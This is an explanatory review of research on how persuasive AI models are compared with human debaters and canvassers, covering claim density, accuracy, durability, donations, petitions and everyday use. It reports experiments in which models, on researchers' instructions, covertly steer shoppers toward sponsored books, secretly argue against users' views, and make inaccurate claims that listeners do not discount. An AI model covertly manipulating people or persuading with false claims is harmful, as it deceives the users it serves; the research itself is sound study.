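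The models also got more people to change sides. They converted 48% of the persuadees who initially opposed the policy, while the groups of human persuaders converted between 24% and 34%. Some of these people were probably near the middle of the scale, where a small shift is enough to change sides, so the comparison between persuaders is more informative than the 48% alone.

### Was the contest fair?

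Debaters train to speak, and canvassers usually meet people face to face, but in this experiment both had to type. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better in speech or in person, where rapport and the persuader's standing may count for more. They also cite evidence that the difference may be small. In earlier research, political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and high-quality listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither finding replaces a test of champion debaters in person, and the researchers leave speech and face-to-face conversation for future work.

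Their November 2026 revision reflects this. It adds "in text-based dialogue" to the June title, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The June conclusion was that the models had beaten the most expert humans "we could recruit" as conversational persuaders. The revision limits that claim to text-based conversation and to the experts "we tested".

A more specific problem is that nobody could copy and paste, and human persuaders could not begin a message while waiting for a reply. Debaters who had spent hours on research therefore had to type out every argument afresh, whereas a campaign worker answering messages could paste in a prepared paragraph. The researchers disabled pasting to stop people from using text written by AI, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down. This could explain more of the model's lead than any other objection to the design, since slowing the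 model to human speed was part of what removed that lead. An experiment that allowed pasting from notes written in advance, under supervision, would show how much the ban disadvantaged the debaters.

The humans in Study 1 also had less to learn from than the models, because earlier experiments had already shown which instructions make a model persuasive. Debaters practiced with real persuadees but received no feedback on how persuasive they had been, and selected laypeople learned only whether they had reached the next round. Coaching removed most of this disadvantage by giving debaters their past results and the model's instructions, but the models still led by 4.1 points.

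Neither fatigue nor waiting time explained the models' lead. Human persuaders often had several conversations in a row, but they were no less effective at the end than at the beginning. Participants assigned to a human persuader waited longer for a partner, but the researchers found that this did not affect the models' advantage.

Dropout may also have biased the results. In each of the three studies, between 4.3% and 5.0% of persuadees never gave a final rating after being matched with a partner. In Study 3 this was equally common with human and model partners, but in Studies 1 and 2 fewer people dropped out when they were talking to a model. If the people who abandoned human persuaders would have been easy to convince, the results would understate how persuasive the humans were.

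To check whether unequal dropout could explain the result, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, which show how much difference the missing people could make in the worst case. Suppose that 97 out of 100 people finish with a model and 95 out of 100 with a human (the numbers are invented). The calculation removes the two people in the model's group who ended up agreeing most, so that both groups have lost the same share, and compares the averages again. The models still led, so unequal dropout can't explain their lead, although the true lead might be somewhat smaller than the main estimate.

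A broader objection is that the participants were paid to take part. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting somebody's attention, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. The psychologist Tom Stafford, commenting on the June version of the study in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), notes that people can choose whether to be open to persuasion at all. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

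Participants were paid equally whether they talked to humans or models, so payment does not obviously make the contest unfair. It could still have helped the models, which wrote much longer messages, because somebody earning £12 an hour may finish a long message that an unpaid reader might abandon after two lines. The researchers also excluded participants who failed a check on whether they were engaging properly, which would have removed some of the least patient readers.

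### Who has not been tested?

Hackenburg and colleagues say that the models' advantage over human strangers may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and they cite research on friends who text each other about voting. A friend can draw on years of shared history and will still be around after the conversation. The debaters and the models had no such relationship with the people they were trying to persuade.

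The contest also left out many people who persuade for a living, including salespeople with a product to sell, negotiators with something to offer in return, trial lawyers and politicians. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) accepts that the experiments robustly show models beating experts at a narrow task, but calls the set-ups "quite contrived". Linch guesses that AI persuasion in a broad sense, which includes mass persuasion, relationship-building and deception, is somewhere between the level of a typical person and that of a typical professional doing their own job.

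That guess is based more on how little impact AI persuasion seems to have had in the world than on the experimental results. Limited impact is ambiguous evidence about ability, since a persuasive model would also have little impact if few people used it or if it struggled to get anyone's attention. But Linch is right that testing professionals at their own job is different from testing them by having them type to strangers about policy. A good salesperson chooses which customers to pursue and when to call back, and no one in these three studies could do either.

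## Why do models persuade better than people?

Models can write much more than people in the same time, and this seems to account for most of their lead. In Study 1 of the expert contest, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To see how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a "constrained AI" to Study 2, alongside the coached debaters and the ordinary AI. It had to keep its messages about as short as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them.

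The waiting was easy to arrange: software drew each delay at random around an average of 92 seconds. Length was harder, because the models followed instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, using the formula

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length (51 words), M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The actual final average was 55 words.

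| Persuader in Study 2 | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Turns | Claims per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | 4 to 5 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 12 |
| Ordinary AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 37 |

At this pace, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained AI was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary one (2.8 to 5.5). Because persuadees were randomly assigned to one version or the other, this is good evidence that the constraint caused the drop. The constrained AI still had a model's broad knowledge and fluent prose, but these did not put it ahead of the debaters.

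The constrained AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation, a little more than the debaters' 280, while the ordinary AI wrote roughly 1,900. These estimates come from multiplying words per turn by the number of turns.

The experiment can't show which part of the constraint mattered, because messages simultaneously became shorter, arrived more slowly and contained fewer claims. Speed alone might matter. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. Sending long messages after a 92-second wait, or short ones immediately, would separate the effects of speed and length.

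### Counting claims

The researchers' own explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in one conversation. The constraint cut the number of claims from about 37 to about 12. It also lowered persuadees' ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7 points.

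Hackenburg and colleagues then plotted persuasive effect against the average number of claims for 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with models. The points lay close to a line, with an R² of 0.89. This statistic compares how far the points are from the line with how far they are from their own average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

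A value of 0.89 means that the line accounts for 89% of the variation between the 13 averages. Each average covers at least 179 conversations, which hides how differently individuals reacted, so the value doesn't measure how much claims explain why a particular person changed their mind. The close fit also doesn't show that claims caused the persuasion, because anything that rises and falls with them, such as the number of words, could fit nearly as well. The researchers partly addressed this by putting the number of words and the number of claims into the same equation, where claims had the stronger association with persuasion.

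The constrained AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, although it made more than twice as many claims, which fits the explanation poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The researchers' line uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of claims adds the same number of points. The ordinary AI's 37 claims are about three doublings above the debaters' total and bring 4.1 more points, or roughly 1.4 per doubling. At that rate, the constrained AI should have beaten the debaters by nearly 2 points, slightly more than its confidence interval allows. Perhaps each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or perhaps length and speed matter apart from the number of claims.

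The researchers also predicted each persuadee's final rating from the number of claims in the conversation and whether the persuader was a model or a person. After accounting for claims, the difference between models and people was 0.9 points. When they included the constrained AI, it was 1.4 points in the opposite direction. Chance could explain both figures, as we would expect if claims accounted for most of the models' lead. But the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random. A persuadee who finds the topic interesting may stay longer, hear more claims and also be more willing to change their mind.

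If making more claims does persuade people, each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

An experiment on conspiracy theories gives better evidence that content matters, not just length. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had a model argue against it. In the first of two experiments, which had 1,290 participants, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling the model to be as brief as possible roughly halved the length of its replies without substantially reducing its effect. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned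 argument substantially reduced the effect, although the model still said the theory was false.

The experiment was designed to detect a halving of the effect, so it may have missed a smaller reduction from shortening the messages. It also shortened them much less than Study 2, which cut messages to less than a fifth of their usual length. Conspiracy theories are also factual claims that evidence can refute, whereas policy disputes are partly about values. Costello and colleagues did not test human persuaders either, but they suggest that people might do as well as the model if they could supply comparable evidence.

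### What makes one model more persuasive than another?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) examined what makes models more or less persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults. All the persuaders were models, so the results show which changes to a model affect its persuasiveness but bear only indirectly on why models beat people.

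| Change | Persuasive effect before, in points | Increase, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with information | 8.3 | 2.3 |
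| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The first row is a prediction from a trend across models of different sizes. The trend was clear among models that the researchers had prepared for conversation in the same way, but size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained by their own methods. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, and differed in post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. The researchers had not trained the newer version to persuade. A company can therefore make a model considerably more persuasive without making it bigger.

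The researchers also tried post-training models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to 9, which matched or slightly exceeded the older GPT-4o. The small Llama needs far less computing power than a leading commercial model. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

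In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, most of them written by versions of a small Llama model. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Training it further on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing.

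The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which kind of training works better. Dalmiere and colleagues used written texts, not conversations. They also first trained their model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasively, and learning from good arguments may have repaired some of the damage from that training. In their experiment, GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text. This is hard to reconcile with the much larger studies and suggests that the texts or the measure may have been flawed.

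In each conversation in the 2025 study, the model received one of eight prompts at random. The most persuasive prompt told it to provide facts and evidence. Telling it to use moral reframing, which means appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. So did telling it to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks questions, listens and shares experiences.

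Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions, and for 75% among the models with company post-training. At 0.3 points per claim, the 25-claim difference between the ordinary AI and the constrained one would produce a gap of 7.5 points, but the actual gap was 4.2, probably because additional claims add less when there are already many.

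Newer models may make more claims when given the same instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a more recent model with the same persuasion prompt made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 study. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the difference may not be entirely due to the model.

### Knowing the listener

In the 2025 study, tailoring arguments to personal data made models only slightly more persuasive, although people who worry about AI persuasion often expect it to work this way. The study tested several methods, including adding a participant's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt and training reward models on details such as age and party affiliation. The average benefit was 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The models' lead over human experts was several times larger than the average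 benefit.

The debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues is still the best evidence that personal data makes models much more persuasive, because GPT-4 clearly beat human debaters only when it had such data. But the experiment's estimates are much less precise than those of the 2025 study, and they are also consistent with a small benefit like the one that study found.

Written appeals show similarly modest effects. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed about 1,300 Americans short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and others matched a different kind of person. Posts by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more money than posts by people in both experiments. Matching the reader helped in one experiment, and matching the wrong kind of person did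 harm in the other. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of everyday decisions, the most persuasive assistant was a neutral one that did not tailor its advice.

Answering what somebody has just said is another kind of tailoring, and it may matter more. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But Costello and colleagues found that a single message was not substantially less effective than a conversation if it addressed the participant's own reasons for believing the conspiracy theory. Some of the benefit of conversation may therefore come from learning which arguments to answer. Conversations also contain more text, which could explain part of the 3.6-point difference.

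Models might also be better at working out what other people know and want, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with a game in which a persuader has to get a target to choose policy proposal A over B and C. The persuader knows what all three would do, while the target knows only part of this and starts out preferring C. Suppose the target values fast technological development, safety and public trust. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and C reduces safety. But revealing that B would improve both development and trust makes the target choose B. Persuaders therefore need to know what the target values and already knows in order to decide which facts to reveal.

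The persuader could see this information about the target in half of the conditions and had to ask for it in the others. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal. The model was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, visible | People, visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bot that chose strictly by its assigned values | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
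| People playing a role with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 failed almost completely when it had to find out what its target knew and wanted. With human targets it did at least as well as human persuaders, although chance could explain its lead when the information was hidden. When the human targets were playing a role and the information was hidden, o3 still asked only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted, while human persuaders asked 1.6. It revealed 4.4 facts per game, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders.

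Moore and colleagues also calculated how the bot would have responded to the messages that o3 sent to these role-players. It would have chosen o3's proposal in 2% of games, compared with 51% for the role-players. The role-players were more helpful than the bot. They could volunteer information, and may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. The bot never made a better choice than they did, so they weren't simply being foolish.

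The results with human targets come from small samples. The researchers excluded more than half of these games, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit their values, and the 94% is based on 18 games. The result against the bot is more reliable because it comes from about 200 games per condition, but it covers only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken. Even so, o3's results show that a model can match human persuaders while doing little to find out what its listener thinks. As in the policy conversations, it mostly supplied more information.

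### Sounding sure

Models may also persuade better because they use more confident language. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, analysed chats from the quiz experiment in which Claude beat paid human persuaders. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them. The researchers estimated that maximizers accounted for 1.5 percentage points of Claude's 7.6-point lead in compliance.

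The evidence for this explanation is limited. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive. Liu and colleagues also warn that counting words ignores how people use them, and that maximizers may be a proxy for some other feature of the models' writing. In the same analysis, word count accounted for an estimated 6.5 points of the lead, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be about zero. Claude wrote around 70 words per question and people wrote 14, so the quiz results are compatible with the explanation that models persuade better because they write more.

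Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their 2026 conversations and did not find it. The models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for confident and cautious wording did not reduce the models' lead. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where a persuader has two or three minutes to make someone believe a single answer, than in a policy discussion, where there is time to present many arguments.

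A friendly manner could also help. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) compared counterarguments by three older models with human replies that had changed somebody's view on the forum ChangeMyView. The models' replies almost always expressed trust in the other person, often with the phrase in the paper's title. In 83% of cases, crowdworkers judged the model's reply more likely than the human one to change the original poster's view. But the crowdworkers were guessing about somebody else, and nobody measured whether the models' replies changed any opinions.

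In the 2026 contest, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

If models persuade by giving information, people might come away from these conversations better informed, but that depends partly on whether the information is true. In the 2025 study, an automated fact-checker with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of them above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

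The methods that increased persuasion tended to make the models' claims less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive version.

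Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personal data. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. It would therefore make about three times as many accurate claims and more than seven times as many inaccurate ones.

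The models' false claims don't seem to make them more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its persuasive effect did not increase. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, more false claims did not go with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce many factual claims quickly may get more of them wrong.

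False claims don't seem to make a persuader less persuasive either. In the 2026 study, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, the R² across the 13 groups fell from 0.89 to 0.75. With so few groups, that difference may not mean much, but it gives no sign that listeners discount false claims.

Persuadees also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this rating and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, which means inaccuracy accounted for a quarter of one percent of the variation in the ratings. Some persuadees may have noticed errors but taken them for honest mistakes, which would weaken the correlation. But persuadees' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, so people's sense of being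 better informed is a poor guide to whether they are.

Researchers would need to test what people know after a conversation, and the quiz comes closest to that. Claude made people more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. In policy conversations, a persuader can also mislead people with true claims by leaving out those that favour the other side, and fact-checking cannot detect this.

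Whether AI persuasion informs people also depends on what it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, and in their 2026 study some models were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. Making a model more accurate need not make it less persuasive. In the 2025 study, training open models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasive effect about the same. But since listeners do not seem to penalise false claims, a campaign that cares only about changing minds has little reason to improve accuracy.

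## Do the effects last, and do they change what people do?

Most of the change in opinion fades within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone who had taken part in the expert contest to rate the same policies again. Of the 4,055 persuadees in the three attitude studies, 2,782 returned, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). The table gives effects in points for the conversations that the researchers could follow up.

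| | Straight after the conversation | At follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| Models' lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

The models kept about 14% of their effect (interval 3% to 26%) and the human persuaders about 5% (interval 0% to 26%). With intervals this wide, there is no good evidence that one kind of persuasion lasts longer than the other. This is still informative, because there was reason to expect the models' effect to fade faster. Long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to be less stable.

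The follow-up was not preregistered, although the researchers reused the equations they had preregistered for the main studies. Nearly a third of the persuadees did not return. The models' lead would look more durable than it is if people who had gone back to their old opinion were especially likely to skip the follow-up after talking to a model. Return rates were about the same for people who had talked to models and to humans, and the lead held when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of people who were missing. But the researchers don't know how well the missing third held on to their new opinions, so the 1.9 points apply only to people willing to answer a second survey.

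The follow-up is also some evidence that participants weren't only being polite to the researchers, since politeness is unlikely to explain why somebody still gave a different answer ten months later. But this applies only to the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points could be real changes of mind that wore off, or could partly be answers people gave to please the researchers.

Earlier follow-ups were shorter and found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If an effect of 12.9 points shrank by 60% every month, only about a thousandth of a point would remain after ten months. The actual figure was 1.9 points, which suggests that the effect fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. The two studies used different models and issues, so this comparison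 is rough.

### Donations and petitions

A change of mind that fades can still matter if the person acts on it first. In Study 4 of the expert contest, persuadees had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a model that discussed something neutral. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023, so asking for donations was much closer to their normal work than arguing about pensions.

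The model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6), so the model's effect was more than three times as large. That ratio would have been about five if the 341 people in the control group had given 3 pence more on average, and about two and a half if they had given 3 pence less. The difference between the two effects, 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1), is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on the control group.

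Most of the difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the model, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 pence higher. People gave from a bonus they had just received, which is easier than making a monthly payment from their own bank account.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning persuadees another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect of either the model or the canvassers. This matters less for a charity than for a political party that wants to keep a new supporter, because the charity keeps the first donation whatever the donor thinks later.

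Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether the conversations that change opinions most are also the ones that get people to act. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After talking to a model for about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

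Conversations with a model about the petition raised the share of people who signed it by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. The experiments had no human persuaders, but the researchers compared their results with earlier randomised experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassing. They found that the models' effects were similar or larger, although results varied a great deal across the earlier experiments.

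Across models and prompts, effects on support for a petition had almost no correlation with effects on signing it. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But these figures come from only 15 and 8 groups. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be fairly strong.

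The comparison between prompts is more convincing. In the second experiment, telling the model to supply information about the issue, as in the contest with debaters, was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the techniques. In the first experiment, the information prompt had nearly three times the effect of other prompts on support for the petition, but about the same effect on signing.

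One explanation is that persuasion changes some people's minds and prompts different people to act. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament doesn't need more facts about it, but may need a reason to sign now.

A model that beats human persuaders at changing opinions therefore won't necessarily beat them at getting people to act. The donation experiment is valuable because it tested action directly and used a different prompt, in which the model was told to explain what individual donations achieve.

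### Choosing a book

In shopping, a conversation also leads straight to a decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. They would receive their chosen book after the experiment. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models. In some groups, the researchers instructed the model to steer participants towards the sponsored books.

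The last column of the table combines whether people noticed that the system was promoting anything with whether they could say which books it was promoting. People who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
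| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced a share of about 20%. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but the share nearly tripled when the model tried to persuade. With labels, the share fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that chance could explain. Hiding the intent made the model less persuasive, by about 20 points.

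Afterwards participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly, so people the model had steered seemed to value their choice about as much as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by about 1 point in the search group.

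The stakes were also low, since most people in every group preferred the dollar to the book they had just picked. Steering people between novels they would trade for a dollar is easier than changing their choice of mortgage. The experiment had no human salesperson for comparison.

### From a paid chat to everyday use

The effects are smaller on a more important question, the choice of a president. In late summer 2024, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Two accounts of the results put the largest shift at about 4 points on a 100-point scale, but they disagree about which voters moved that far. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the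 effect of advertisements measured in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 towards Harris.

In the week before Canada's 2025 federal election, the effect there was nearly three times as large as in the United States. The Canadian effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from using facts and data. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, which is close to the result for GPT-4o on policy issues.

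One referee who reviewed an earlier version of the paper for *Nature* pointed out that a person who moves from 100 to 98 has not changed their vote. Another noted that the study did not measure turnout or any other real behaviour, and that people who agree to talk to a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

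What would happen if a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks quietly took a side? Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant to find out. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

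- 1,422 people got an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- 1,106 people got an ordinary assistant.
- 632 people got an ordinary assistant and then, at the end, one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.069). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. To illustrate the difference, Velez and colleagues treated one question as a referendum on paying every adult $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation by 21 (16.9 to 24.9).

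The covert assistant seldom had a chance to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had picked a topic that connects easily to jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

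Rarity can't explain the whole difference. Secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share estimates the effect on the people it actually reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert messages also contained much less about basic income, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

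Timing exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had heard the covert arguments weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of actually hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, two fifths of the open conversation's effect. That group was not random, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as GPT-4o's did, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, still well above 0.034.

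People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it detectably less during the study, but the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so this is weak evidence about whether ordinary customers would leave.

A more determined company could probably produce a larger effect. The secret instructions told the assistant to raise the subject briefly and at most once per conversation, and the researchers did not train it to persuade. But they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and the effect would probably have been smaller on a more divisive one.

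Models may also influence people without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five models on subjects such as mental health, marketing and politics. Of the replies they analysed, 99.96% contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones.

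The audit suggests that models supply reasons and evidence by default, which is the style that works best in experiments on attitudes. Its figures don't show how often models change people's minds, because the users were simulated and had no opinions to measure. The audit also counted encouragement and giving a logical reason as persuasion techniques, though a logical reason is usually what somebody asking for advice wants.

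### Is skill or attention the limit?

The eight-week study supports an argument that several researchers had already made, which is that mass persuasion depends more on reaching people and holding their attention than on skill. Hackenburg and colleagues called attention a "critical bottleneck" in their 2025 study. The argument amounts to a multiplication:

average shift in the population = share of people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

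Suppose a campaign gets 1% of voters to complete a conversation with a model like those in the expert contest. If each of them shifts by 12.9 points, the average shift across all voters is 0.13 points, falling to about 0.02 after ten months. Human persuaders who reached the same voters would produce an initial shift of 0.07 points, but they would produce 0.15 if they reached 2% of voters, so doubling the audience would increase the shift more than replacing the humans with models. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that audiences for digital content vary far more in size than messages vary in persuasiveness.

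Research on campaigns gives the argument some support. Velez and colleagues cite 59 experiments in which political advertising had small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience. They also cite a review of 49 field experiments that described the persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections as minimal. Their own covert assistant had about as much effect as a campaign advertisement has on a candidate's popularity.

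However, the effects of advertisements may not tell us much about the effects of conversations. In two experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. An earlier study had found chatbots and such advertisements about equally persuasive. The newer result counters the claim that political messages can never have large effects, but not the claim about attention, because an advertisement can reach someone who is waiting for a football match to resume, while a conversation needs that person to reply.

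Models could expand the audience for persuasion as well as raise the effect on each person, because a canvasser can hold only a few conversations an hour, while a model can hold thousands at once. American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to answer the replies. Hundreds of millions of people also choose to talk to chatbots every week.

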